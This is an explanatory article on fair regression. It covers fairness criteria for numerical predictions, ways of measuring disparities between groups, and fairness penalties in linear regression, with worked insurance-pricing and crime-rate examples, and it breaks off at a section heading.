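# Fairness penalties, data reweighting and adversarial debiasing for regression models

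## What unfairness means for a model that predicts a number

Fair regression is the part of machine learning concerned with limiting how far a model's numerical predictions differ between groups of people. The predicted number may be a salary, an insurance premium, a patient's expected medical costs or a town's crime rate. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute, written A below. It can be a category, such as sex or race, or a quantity, such as age. Most early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with classification, where a model chooses between categories, such as approving or refusing a loan. But Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) point out in *Fair Regression* that the people who make such decisions often work from a score and resist software that gives them a yes or no, because a score preserves their autonomy.

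### Regression, and why hiding the attribute is not enough

Fitting a regression model means choosing a function f that turns the inputs X (say a driver's car, mileage and address) into a prediction f(X) close to the outcome Y (the cost of that driver's claims). The usual yardstick is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and outcome over the n people in the training data:

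MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Mean squared error (MSE) counts one error of 200 euros as much as four errors of 100. It is lowest when the model predicts the average outcome among people with the same inputs, written E[Y | X]. So if 20-year-old drivers cost more than 40-year-olds, an insurer that sets prices using a model with age as an input will charge the younger drivers more.

Real premiums follow this pattern. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) fitted a regression to about 36,000 liability premiums that one German car insurer charged in 2011. Men aged 36 to 40 paid roughly 267 euros a year less than otherwise similar men aged 17 to 20, and men aged 81 to 85 paid about 118 euros more. Men paid 470 euros on average.

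An obvious remedy is to withhold the sensitive attribute. A model that receives A when it predicts is group-aware, and one that does not is group-blind. Blindness fails when the remaining inputs include a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about A. Height is a proxy for sex, to take an example from Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*. The mechanism is visible in a formula that Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give for the best group-blind prediction:

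E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] · P(A = a | X)

The right-hand side weights each group's group-aware prediction by the probability that a person with inputs X belongs to that group. Minimising the MSE produces this weighting without anyone programming it. Suppose men cost 600 euros in claims and women 400, whatever they drive, and that men make up 80% of the owners of powerful cars but 30% of the owners of small ones. A blind model will charge 560 euros for the powerful car and 460 for the small one. The whole difference of 100 euros arises because the owner of the powerful car is more likely to be male.

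There was a similar worry when the European Union barred insurers from using gender as a rating factor from 21 December 2012. In the German data, men's cars averaged 84 kilowatts and women's 68, and women aged 21 to 25 paid about 129 euros less than comparable men. When Aseervatham and colleagues dropped gender from their model, the correlation between actual and predicted premiums barely moved, from 0.838 to 0.836. That is weak evidence on its own, since gender hardly affected prices between the ages of 26 and 65. They also compared the model without gender to a benchmark from the economists Pope and Sydnor, who fit the model with gender included, so that engine power keeps only its own effect, and then average gender out when predicting. The two methods gave nearly identical premiums for middle-aged drivers but diverged for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, so part of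 the original gender difference survived through the proxies.

Huang and Hooker (2026) found similar evidence on race in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They examined quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois and found that all of them charged more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, by 34 to 158 dollars a year. Their test for proxies flagged 16 of the 34. Because the data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, Huang and Hooker treat the result as an illustration and don't judge any single insurer. Regulators in Colorado and New York State have begun to require companies to show that their pricing is free of such discrimination.

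### Five criteria

Limiting a disparity requires defining it. Five definitions are common for regression, and a model can satisfy one while badly violating another.

**Demographic parity** requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same for every value of A:

P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every a and z

It suits an organisation that produces scores for others to act on because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the same equality then holds whatever cut-off others later use to turn the scores into yes/no decisions.

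**Mean parity** requires only equal averages:

E[f(X) | A = a] = E[f(X)] for every a

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a job site that recommends salaries. The site might want mean parity, meaning comparable average recommendations across demographic profiles, without needing identical distributions. For two groups, the parity gap measures the departure from mean parity as the difference between their average predictions. An attribute A like age takes many values, so there is no single pair of averages to subtract. The paper instead uses DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across the values of A, or Var(E[f(X) | A]), which is zero exactly when mean parity holds.

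**Separation** brings in the true outcome. Among people with the same outcome, predictions must not depend on A:

P(f(X) ≤ z | Y = y, A = a) = P(f(X) ≤ z | Y = y) for every a, y and z

Separation requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome, so it suits developers who have reason to trust the recorded outcomes. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, prefer it to demographic parity because a perfect predictor satisfies separation but violates demographic parity whenever outcomes differ between groups. A simple summary is the same-outcome gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions among people with the same outcome.

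**Equalised residuals** concern the error (the residual) and leave the prediction free to vary:

P(Y − f(X) ≤ r | A = a) = P(Y − f(X) ≤ r) for every a and r

The clearest case for this criterion comes from public payments to health insurers. In parts of the American market, a formula predicts each member's medical spending so that insurers with sicker members receive more. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, give a hypothetical example in which people with mental health and substance use disorders cost 10,000 dollars on average but the formula predicts 8,000. The insurer is underpaid by an average of 2,000 dollars for each such member, so it has a reason to design plans that deter them. Equal predictions across groups would make this worse, since many of the groups whose spending the formulas underpredict do cost more. Zink and Rose therefore compare the average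 residual in the group with the average residual among everyone else, a weaker version of the criterion that considers only means. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) applies the same comparison to several groups at once, each against a reference group.

**Bounded group loss** sets a ceiling ζ on the average loss in every group. With squared error as the loss:

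E[(Y − f(X))² | A = a] ≤ ζ for every a

A ceiling on each group's error suits a service that has to work acceptably for everybody. Agarwal and colleagues mention speech and face recognition. The ceiling doesn't push the model to do worse on one group to match another. If no available model gets some group under the ceiling, they take that as a sign to collect more data on the group or find better inputs for it.

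Car insurance, which Grari and colleagues use to contrast parity with equalised residuals, shows how far these criteria can diverge. In an invented example, young drivers cost 900 euros a year on average and older drivers 400, the two groups are equal in size, and the insurer has to break even. Under mean parity both groups pay 650 on average, so older drivers pay 250 more than they cost and young drivers 250 less. Equalised residuals leave the premiums at 900 and 400, provided that claims scatter around those averages in the same way in both groups. Premiums of 950 and 450 would also satisfy equalised residuals, because the overcharge of 50 is the same for both ages. Suppose one young and one older driver each happened to cost 600. If age is the model's only input, it predicted 900 for the young driver and 400 for the older one. The model therefore has a same-outcome gap of 500 and fails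 separation, even though its errors have the same distribution in both groups.

Some actuaries doubt that group fairness criteria belong in pricing at all. Lindholm and colleagues construct a case with two permitted inputs, X₁ and X₂, in which the expected claim is X₁ and the sensitive attribute, A, adds nothing to the prediction once the inputs are known. Charging X₁ seems uncontroversial but violates both demographic parity and separation, only because X₁ and X₂ correlate with A (at 0.1 and 0.9) among this insurer's customers. A competitor whose customers showed no link between X₁ and A could charge the same price and satisfy demographic parity. The objection is stronger where the inputs are accepted causes of risk, and European Commission guidance does allow true risk factors that correlate with gender. It is weaker where past discrimination has shaped the inputs or the recorded outcomes,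 which the example doesn't consider.

### What changes from classification

Demographic parity and separation both began as criteria for classifiers, according to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), and an auditor can check whether a classifier meets them mostly by counting. In a lender's model, the positive class is the applicants it approves. Demographic parity means approving the same share of each group. Separation becomes equalised odds, which means approving the same share of good borrowers in each group and the same share of bad ones. Many classifiers first compute a score, as Charpentier (2022) explains in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, but then use a threshold to turn it into a decision. A regression model outputs only the number, so it has no positive class for an auditor to count.

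This problem is worst for separation, which compares people with the same outcome. Xi and Yu observe that in regression the same value may not occur even twice in the training data. For example, only one driver may have had claims of exactly 1,437 euros. Any check therefore has to use data from people with similar outcomes, so the result is an estimate that depends on how that data is used.

The other change is that groups with the same average prediction can still have different distributions of predictions. This can't happen with yes/no predictions, because if 30% of each group get a yes, the other 70% get a no, so mean parity and demographic parity coincide. For numerical predictions, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) warn in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that criteria that compare only averages can miss differences in variance between groups.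 If predicted salaries run from 30,000 to 90,000 for men and from 55,000 to 65,000 for women, both may average 60,000 while every predicted salary above 65,000 goes to a man. Errors can differ in spread as well. In the insurance example of Lindholm and colleagues, the errors average zero at every value of A, but their formulas imply that the variance of the errors is 1.19 where A is 0 and 4.43 where A is 2.

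Sometimes only one end of the distribution matters. A hospital, for example, may give intensive monitoring only to patients whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold, so differences among patients well below it don't affect who is monitored. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' distributions to agree only from the threshold upwards, with the same share of each group below it. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, instead match the groups at a few chosen quantiles or cut-offs. They note that pay-reporting rules in the EU and the UK already use medians and quartiles. Both methods are meant to avoid the loss of accuracy that full demographic parity tends to cause.

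An average error can also hide a problem in the tail. *Intersectional Divergence* (Germino, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose risk scores have the same mean absolute error for a privileged and an unprivileged group. Among high-risk clients, where mistakes cost the firm most, the errors are larger for the unprivileged group, but smaller errors on that group's other clients offset them in the average. Bounded group loss would not detect this if it were applied only to each group's overall average error.

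### Routes to a fairer model

Three families of methods act before or during training. A fairness penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with a measured disparity, and its weight sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up to reduce that disparity. Kamishima and colleagues published an early version for yes/no classifiers in 2012. Reweighting gives the training examples unequal weights to remove an unwanted association from the data before an ordinary model is trained on them. Kamiran and colleagues devised it for classification, and Xi and Yu extended it to continuous outcomes. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to recover A from the first model's predictions, while training the first model to prevent this. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, and the early fairness versions paired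 the adversary with a classifier. A fourth family, post-processing, adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model, as Le Nhat and colleagues and Charpentier and colleagues do.

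## Choosing the disparity to remove and measuring it

A developer has to decide which disparity to reduce before deciding how, because reducing one can increase another. Steinberg and colleagues showed this on Communities and Crime, a public data set for predicting violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. They compared communities with a Black majority to the rest, trained a linear model with a penalty on the same-outcome gap, and gradually raised the penalty's weight. Separation improved, but the model lost sufficiency, which it had almost satisfied at the start. Sufficiency means that among communities with the same predicted crime rate, the actual rate does not depend on race. An insurer who wants a 500-euro premium to represent the same expected claims in every group needs sufficiency, so separation would be a poor choice.

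### What decides the choice

The choice of disparity depends most on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Separation, equalised residuals and bounded group loss all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so any bias in the records carries over to these measures. Suppose two towns have the same true rate of violent crime, 10 per 1,000 residents, but the police record 10 in one and 14 in the other because they patrol it more heavily. A model that predicts 10 and 14 matches the records exactly and so satisfies all three criteria. Xi and Yu state that they assume the outcomes are accurate and fair, and they leave domain experts to judge whether that is true.

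Demographic parity and mean parity do not depend on the recorded outcomes, so they are the natural choice when those records are suspect. However, they count every difference between groups as a disparity, including real ones. Xi and Yu also criticize parity for encouraging laziness, since a developer can satisfy it without reducing anyone's prediction errors.

If the outcomes are sound, the choice among the other criteria depends on the harm. A formula that underpays insurers for certain patients calls for equalised residuals, and a service that works badly for one group calls for bounded group loss. Separation fits the complaint that two people with the same outcome received different predictions.

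The choice of measure also depends on how the prediction will be used. If the prediction is the amount someone pays or receives, a gap in averages is a gap in money, and mean parity may be enough. If someone will later apply a cut-off, equal averages guarantee little about the share of each group that passes it. In the earlier salary example, a cut-off of 65,000 would select only men. A developer who knows the cut-off can compare these shares directly, but one who doesn't needs demographic parity over the whole distribution.

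The form of the attribute also limits which measures an analyst can use. All the measures below work for two groups, but with seven groups there are 21 pairs to compare. With a continuous attribute such as age, the data may contain only one person at each exact value, so the analyst has to smooth over neighbouring ages or group ages into bands before averaging. Smoothing can become impractical with many continuous attributes at once.

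### Comparing averages and distributions

The parity gap is the simplest measure. For two groups of n₁ and n₀ people:

gap = (1/n₁) Σ f(xᵢ) over group 1 − (1/n₀) Σ f(xᵢ) over group 0

The gap has the same units as the prediction, so a manager or a judge can understand it, but it doesn't measure spread. To compute the same-outcome gap, the analyst sorts people into bands with similar outcomes, finds the gap within each band and averages the results. Xi and Yu object that someone has to decide where the bands begin and end. Wide bands also mix people whose outcomes differ, so the gap includes part of the real difference between groups.

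The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance compares whole distributions, and *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (2021) uses a distance of this kind to measure demographic parity:

KS = max over z of |P(f(X) ≤ z | A = 1) − P(f(X) ≤ z | A = 0)|

The KS distance is the largest difference in selection rates that any single cut-off could produce. If the salaries in the earlier example are spread evenly over their ranges (30,000 to 90,000 for men, 55,000 to 65,000 for women), the parity gap is zero and the KS distance is 0.42. The KS distance ignores how much money separates the groups' predictions. If the model predicted 60,100 for every man and 60,000 for every woman, the distance would be 1, its maximum. Small samples also inflate it. Two groups of 100 people drawn from the same distribution have a distance of about 0.12 on average.

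For a continuous attribute, DPVar replaces the pair of group averages with a curve. The analyst fits a second regression, h, which predicts f(X) from A alone and so estimates the average prediction at each value of A. DPVar is the variance of that curve:

DPVar ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (h(aᵢ) − h̄)²

Here h̄ is the average of h over the n people. Petrulionyte and colleagues fit h on one half of the evaluation data, compute the variance on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. If h has fitted noise, it will still vary on the held-out half, so a small positive DPVar is weak evidence of a disparity. If h is too rigid, such as a straight line, the estimate will be too low.

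DPVar also gives little weight to small groups. For two groups, it equals p(1 − p) times the squared parity gap, where p is one group's share of the population. If the groups are equal in size, a gap of 500 euros gives a DPVar of 62,500, whose square root is 250 euros. If one group makes up 2% of customers, the same gap gives a DPVar of only 4,900, whose square root is 70 euros. The gap itself is therefore a better measure to report when the concern is a small minority.

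Jiang and colleagues proposed a close relative in 2022 under the name generalised demographic parity (GDP). *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) gives the formula, in which m(a) is the average prediction at A = a, m̄ is the overall average and p(a) is the density of A:

GDP = ∫ |m(a) − m̄| p(a) da

GDP keeps the units of the prediction and is less sensitive than DPVar to a few extreme values of A. Despite its name, it is zero under mean parity and doesn't measure differences in spread. The usual estimator smooths the predictions over a grid of attribute values, which becomes infeasible with many attributes. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculated that, for ten demographic attributes in Communities and Crime with 18 grid values each, the grid has about 3.6 trillion points and would need 28.6 petabytes of memory for a batch of 200 communities. They compressed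 the ten attributes into two, which kept 63.7% of the variance. DPVar needs no grid, although they warn that fitting h also gets harder as attributes are added.

A simulated problem in the same paper shows that these two measures do not capture how the spread of predictions changes with A. One input's average varies with A, while the other's average stays at zero and its spread varies with A. A linear model that gives these inputs weights b₁ and b₂ has a DPVar of b₁², whatever b₂ is. At the most accurate value of b₂, the predictions are spread about three times as widely at some ordinary values of A as at others.

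### Detecting any dependence at all

Demographic parity for a continuous attribute means that the prediction and A are statistically independent, so a measure of it has to respond to every kind of link between them. One candidate is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which works on pairs of people. One kernel, a function that scores similarity, compares their predictions and another compares their attributes. HSIC is large when pairs with similar predictions also tend to have similar attributes:

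HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

K̃ and L̃ are the tables of similarity scores for predictions and attributes, centred so that every row and column averages zero. The choice of kernels determines which kinds of dependence HSIC detects. With Gaussian kernels, whose scores fall smoothly with distance, the exact value is zero only when predictions and attributes are independent. With linear kernels, which multiply the two values, HSIC reduces to a squared covariance. In 2017, Pérez-Suay and colleagues released a version with a Gaussian kernel for the attribute and a linear one for the prediction. It detects any change in the average prediction across attribute values, but not changes in spread.

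People often use the linear version because it needs fewer computing resources. Petrulionyte and colleagues chose it for their benchmark because a single similarity table for their largest task, which had 66,666 training rows, would have had about 4.4 billion entries. HSIC has no natural scale, so a value of 0.01 is hard to interpret without something to compare it to.

Maximal correlation (HGR) does have a scale, from 0 to 1:

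HGR(f(X), A) = sup over u and v of corr(u(f(X)), v(A))

The functions u and v can be any transformations with finite, non-zero variance. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that HGR is zero if and only if the prediction and the attribute are independent. HGR is easy to calculate when both variables take only a few values. It is the second-largest singular value of a table whose entries are P(j, k)/√(P(j)P(k)), the joint probability of each pair of values divided by the square root of the product of their separate probabilities.

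Continuous variables have no such table, and nobody can search every possible u and v. Grari and colleagues describe three approximations. One smooths the data into an estimated density, another tries random non-linear transformations, and their own trains two neural networks to act as u and v. Too narrow a search underestimates HGR, while too flexible a search on a small sample fits noise and overestimates it. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states that no accurate estimation method is known for continuous attributes and gives this as its motivation for GDP. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) treats its neural HGR as only an estimate and adds a metric that divides the attribute into groups. HGR also ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if premiums differed only by one cent per year of age.

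Grari and colleagues also apply HGR to the residual Y − f(X). Replacing the prediction with the residual turns any measure described so far into a measure of equalised residuals. Measuring bounded group loss requires only the average loss in each group.

### A case with zero correlation

Ordinary correlation, which every statistics package computes, can be zero even when one variable completely determines another. Grari and colleagues give the example of a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, which has zero correlation with its own square. Suppose an insurer's drivers have ages spread evenly from 20 to 80, and let A = (age − 50)/30, which runs from −1 to 1. The insurer charges 400 + 300·A² euros, so a driver of 50 pays 400 euros, drivers of 20 and 80 pay 700, and the average premium is 500. Age completely determines the premium, but the covariance between A and A² is E[A³] − E[A]·E[A²]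 = 0, because positive and negative values cancel.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Correlation of age and premium | 0 |
| HSIC with linear kernels | 0 |
| Parity gap, under 50 against over 50 | 0 |
| KS distance, under 50 against over 50 | 0 |
| Parity gap, ages 40–60 against the rest | 133 euros |
| KS distance, ages 40–60 against the rest | 1 |
| DPVar | 8,000 (square root: 89 euros) |
| GDP | 77 euros |
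| HGR | 1 |

Splitting the drivers at age 50 hides the disparity as completely as correlation does, because every driver of 30 has a counterpart of 70 who pays the same 533 euros. Even the KS distance, which compares full distributions, is zero for that split. A similar pattern appears in the German premiums that Aseervatham and colleagues studied, where men in their late thirties paid less than both the youngest and the oldest drivers.

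### Measuring separation

Steinberg and colleagues avoid outcome bands by turning the problem round. Under separation, the prediction carries no information about a person's group beyond what the outcome already carries. So they train one classifier to estimate the probability of each group from the outcome and the prediction together, and another to estimate it from the outcome alone. Writing ŷᵢ for the prediction f(xᵢ) and ρ for the classifiers' probabilities, their density-ratio measure is:

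r̂_sep = (1/n) Σᵢ [ρ(1 | yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/ρ(0 | yᵢ, ŷᵢ)] · [ρ(0 | yᵢ)/ρ(1 | yᵢ)]

If a person's outcome leaves the two groups equally likely and the prediction raises the probability of group 1 to 80%, that person adds a ratio of 4 to the average. A value of 1 means no violation. The alternative is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reduces the uncertainty about the group that remains once the outcome is known. Dividing by that remaining uncertainty gives a scale from 0 to 1:

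Î_sep = Σᵢ log[ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)] / (−Σᵢ log ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ))

Steinberg and colleagues tested both measures on 1,000 simulated people. Fair predictions gave a ratio of 1.02 and a mutual information of −0.006, which is negative only because of how it was estimated. Shifting one group's predictions raised the values to 9.7 and 0.89. Making the groups' predictions differ in variance instead gave 1.7 and 0.32, so both measures detect differences that a same-outcome gap can miss.

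The weakness of this approach is that a poor classifier extracts no information from the prediction and makes an unfair model look fair. Steinberg and colleagues concede that this is hard to distinguish from real fairness. One person with a tiny probability in the denominator can also dominate the average ratio. In the crime experiment, the ratio reached a satisfactory level at a lower penalty weight than mutual information did, which Steinberg and colleagues attribute to unfairness to one group offsetting unfairness to the other in the average. With exact probabilities, the offsetting could never be complete, because the true average ratio is at least 1 and equals 1 only under separation. Steinberg and colleagues found mutual information more robust than the ratio, and it also handles more than two groups.

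Neither measure accepts a continuous attribute. Xi and Yu fill that gap by replacing the classifiers with linear regressions that predict A, and by assuming that A is normally distributed around each regression line:

Ĉ_sep = (1/n) Σᵢ log[ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)]

On the data used to fit the regressions, this simplifies to log(σ₂/σ₁), where σ₁ is the typical error when predicting A from the outcome and the prediction, and σ₂ is the typical error when predicting A from the outcome alone. Because the regressions are linear, the measure can miss a U-shaped pattern like the one in the insurance example. It does show that splitting a continuous attribute into two groups loses information. For an ordinary model on the crime data, Xi and Yu report 0.099 when race is a yes/no variable and 0.205 when it is a percentage.

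Their formulas are inconsistent. The definition conditions on the outcome, but the regression that should supply ρ(a | y) predicts A from the prediction, which gives ρ(a | ŷ). Taken literally, the measure would test sufficiency, which is whether the outcome adds no information about A once the prediction is known. A model that predicts the same number for everyone satisfies separation, yet the literal formula would show a violation whenever average outcomes vary with A. An accurate model could score well even if its predictions differed by group among people with the same outcome.

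This is probably a mistake in the write-up, not in the calculation. On the law school and crime data, Ĉ_sep falls along with Î_sep under every method Xi and Yu tried, whereas in the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, sufficiency got worse as separation improved. Anyone who reimplements the measure should use the outcome in the second regression.

### How far the measures agree

Because so many approximations are in use, two analysts could rank the fairness of the same models differently. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, checked how often measures disagree. They trained 22 models, from random forests to neural networks, on each of three public data sets. The models predicted law students' grades, communities' violent crime and patients' medical charges, with race as the sensitive attribute in the first two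 and gender in the third. They scored every model with four measures of demographic parity and two of separation, and computed rank correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the 22 models in the same order.

| Measures compared | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity: Agarwal and colleagues' discretised measure and KS distance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
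| Parity: KS distance and HGR | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Parity: KS distance and density ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Parity: HGR and density ratio | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Separation: density ratio and Mary and colleagues' measure | 0.86 | 0.64 | −0.17 |

The near-perfect agreement in the top row is expected, since both measures compare cumulative distributions. Some of the disagreement elsewhere is expected too, because HGR doesn't depend on the size of a disparity and the KS distance measures only the gap at the worst cut-off. The insurance figures are harder to explain. With 22 models, a rank correlation below about 0.4 is hard to distinguish from chance, so on that data set an analyst can't infer how models rank on one separation measure from how they rank on the other. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that charges differ so little by gender that the models' scores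 are mostly noise.

The density ratio looks worst in these results, perhaps because its rankings depend on the classifier used to estimate it. In a follow-up study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) kept the models and data sets but changed that classifier. Three variants of logistic regression ranked the models almost identically. But parity rankings from a more flexible version with a polynomial kernel had correlations of only 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 with those from one variant, ridge, on the three data sets.

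They traced part of the problem to extreme probabilities. For one model on the crime data, the classifier was more than 99.9% certain which group each of 112 communities belonged to, and the estimated parity ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced the ratio to 46.17, capping at 0.99 reduced it to 8.19, and capping at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94. The exact ratio for demographic parity, like that for separation, is never below 1, so 0.94 cannot be the true value.

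The difficulty grows as the groups move apart. If two equally large groups have normally distributed predictions whose means are δ standard deviations apart, the exact ratio is (1 + exp(δ²))/2. This is 1.9 when δ = 1, 28 when δ = 2 and about 2 million when δ = 3.9. Most of that last value comes from predictions so extreme that a sample of 1,000 will contain few or none.

Almajed and colleagues simulated data of this kind, with distances from 0 to 3.9. Among the data sets with the widest separation, the scores from logistic regression still correlated with the true values at 0.96, but those from the polynomial version did so at −0.21. Logistic regression has an advantage here because it has exactly the right form for normal groups with equal spread, while the right form for real data isn't known in advance.

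Almajed and colleagues recommend reporting several measures. This helps only if the developer has already decided which one matters, because otherwise they can easily pick whichever looks best. In a sensible report on separation, the developer would choose the classifier beforehand, show how far the groups' predictions overlap, and give the same-outcome gap in euros or crimes alongside the mutual information.

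### When the attribute may be used

All of these measures require data on the sensitive attribute, and European law treats using it to set prices differently from using it to look for bias. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption that had let member states allow insurers to vary premiums and benefits by sex, and the resulting ban on pricing insurance by gender took effect in 2012. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and appropriate safeguards are in place.

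## Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss

A fairness penalty makes a measured disparity part of what the model minimises during training:

minimise MSE(f) + λ · D(f)

Here D(f) is the disparity and λ is its weight, which is zero for the ordinary model. Developers usually train the model with many values of λ and choose one of the resulting models. Training requires the sensitive attribute but the finished model doesn't, so developers can also use a penalty to train group-blind models.

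Some methods instead minimise the MSE subject to a limit, D(f) ≤ ε. In convex problems, where any local minimum is also the global one, every limit matches some weight, so both forms give the same models. A limit is easier to write into a policy than a weight, which means little without the units of D. With predictions in euros, the squared parity gap has the same units as the MSE, while HGR never exceeds 1 and needs a much larger weight to have any effect.

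Penalties differ mainly in which kinds of dependence on A they respond to. For a continuous attribute such as age, the main ones compare as follows:

| Penalty | Average prediction rises steadily with A | Average prediction is U-shaped in A | Only the spread changes with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that a linear regression on A explains | yes | no | no |
| HSIC with linear kernels | yes | no | no |
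| HSIC with a Gaussian kernel for A only | yes | yes | no |
| DPVar | yes | yes | no |
| HGR | yes | yes | yes |

### Equal averages in linear regression

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, were the first to study linear regression under constraints of this kind. A linear model predicts w·x + b, so its parity gap is w·d, where d is the difference between the two groups' average inputs. Setting the gap to zero adds a single linear equation in the weights w, and least squares with such an equation has an exact solution. The penalised version, with D = (w·d)², is just as simple:

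gap(λ) = gap(0) / (1 + λq), where q = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and q is large when the inputs separate the groups well.

The earlier insurer, whose only input is the type of car, charges 560 euros for a powerful car and 460 for a small one, so men pay about 50 euros more than women on average. If half of its customers own powerful cars, a weight of 1 halves that gap, and a weight of 9 cuts it to 5 euros. The price difference between the cars shrinks in proportion, from 100 euros to 50 and then to 10, because reducing it is the only way to narrow the gap in a model with one input. A model with more inputs could rely more on those unrelated to sex.

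The squared penalty never removes the gap completely. A penalty on the absolute gap removes it at a finite weight, about 99 in this example. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) adds the absolute gap to a retailer's pricing model as a safeguard, in case the adversary meant to make prices independent of group fails to converge.

Calders and colleagues also constrained the average residual to be equal across groups, which gives another linear equation in w. In a group-blind model, this constraint can produce odd prices. The insurer's male customers cost 200 euros more on average than its female customers, so equal average residuals require men to pay 200 euros more on average. The model can charge men more only through the type of car, so it must charge 708 euros for a powerful car and 312 for a small one. A man with a small car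 then pays 312 euros although he costs the insurer 600, and a woman with a powerful car pays 708 although she costs 400.

An accepted cause sometimes explains part of a gap, as when one group in a salary model earns more partly because it works longer hours. To account for this, Calders and colleagues estimate each person's propensity, the probability of belonging to one of the groups given the explanatory attributes. They then divide people into clusters with similar propensities to compare people in similar circumstances. The result depends heavily on which attributes someone accepts as explanations. If hours worked themselves reflect discrimination, the method will treat that part of the gap as justified.

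A penalty on averages has no effect on differences in spread or in the tails. In the earlier salary example, the penalty is already zero, so changing its weight would not change the model.

### Pairs of people with similar outcomes

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, compare people instead of averages. They take pairs with one person from each group and give most weight to pairs with similar outcomes. Their group penalty is:

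D = [ (1/(n₁n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) ]²

One version of the penalty standardises the outcomes and weights each pair by k = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). A pair with identical outcomes has a weight of 1, a pair one standard deviation apart has 0.37, and a pair two standard deviations apart has 0.02. This gives a smooth version of the same-outcome gap that needs no bands. But pairs a full standard deviation apart still have substantial weight, so the penalty partly reflects real differences in outcomes, as it does with wide bands. If k is constant, the penalty becomes the squared parity gap.

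In the group penalty, an overestimate for one member of a group can offset an underestimate for another. The individual penalty rules this out by squaring each difference before adding:

D = (1/(n₁n₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

The individual penalty is much stricter. With constant k, it equals the squared parity gap plus the variance of predictions in each group, so it also penalizes differences between predictions within the same group. Berk and colleagues' weights reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. With their weights, if both groups' outcomes follow the same standard normal distribution, a model that predicts every outcome perfectly has a penalty of 0.18, while one that predicts the same number for everyone has a penalty of zero.

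Both penalties are convex, so standard solvers find the best model for each weight. To compare data sets, Berk and colleagues defined the price of fairness:

PoF(t) = (lowest MSE with a penalty of at most t times the original) / (MSE without a penalty)

A price of 1.2 at t = 0.1 would mean that cutting the penalty by 90% raises the MSE by 20%. Berk and colleagues computed these prices on six data sets, two of which had numerical outcomes. One was Communities and Crime, and the other held the prison sentences of 5,969 inmates, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The price was low for the sentences, but for the crime rates it rose steadily as the limit tightened. On most data sets, the individual penalty had a higher price than the group penalty. Giving each group its own model barely helped on most of them, which they attribute to overfitting.

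Berk and colleagues also report that on every data set the model approached a constant as λ grew. The individual penalty explains this, but the group penalty doesn't, because even an infinite λ would make it impose only one equation on the model's weights. A more likely cause is the second penalty they used to keep the weights small. They chose its strength separately for each λ, using the sum of loss and weighted disparity on held-out data, and the chosen strength rose with λ. When λ is large, that sum is mostly noise in the measured disparity, and shrinking the weights reduces the noise.

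For the crime result, Berk and colleagues say they grouped communities by whether Black residents outnumbered every other racial group, but the columns they name, such as blackPerCap, contain income per head. The population shares are in other columns, such as racepctblack. If their code used the columns named in the paper, the groups did not reflect the communities' racial make-up.

### A limit on the variance that the attribute explains

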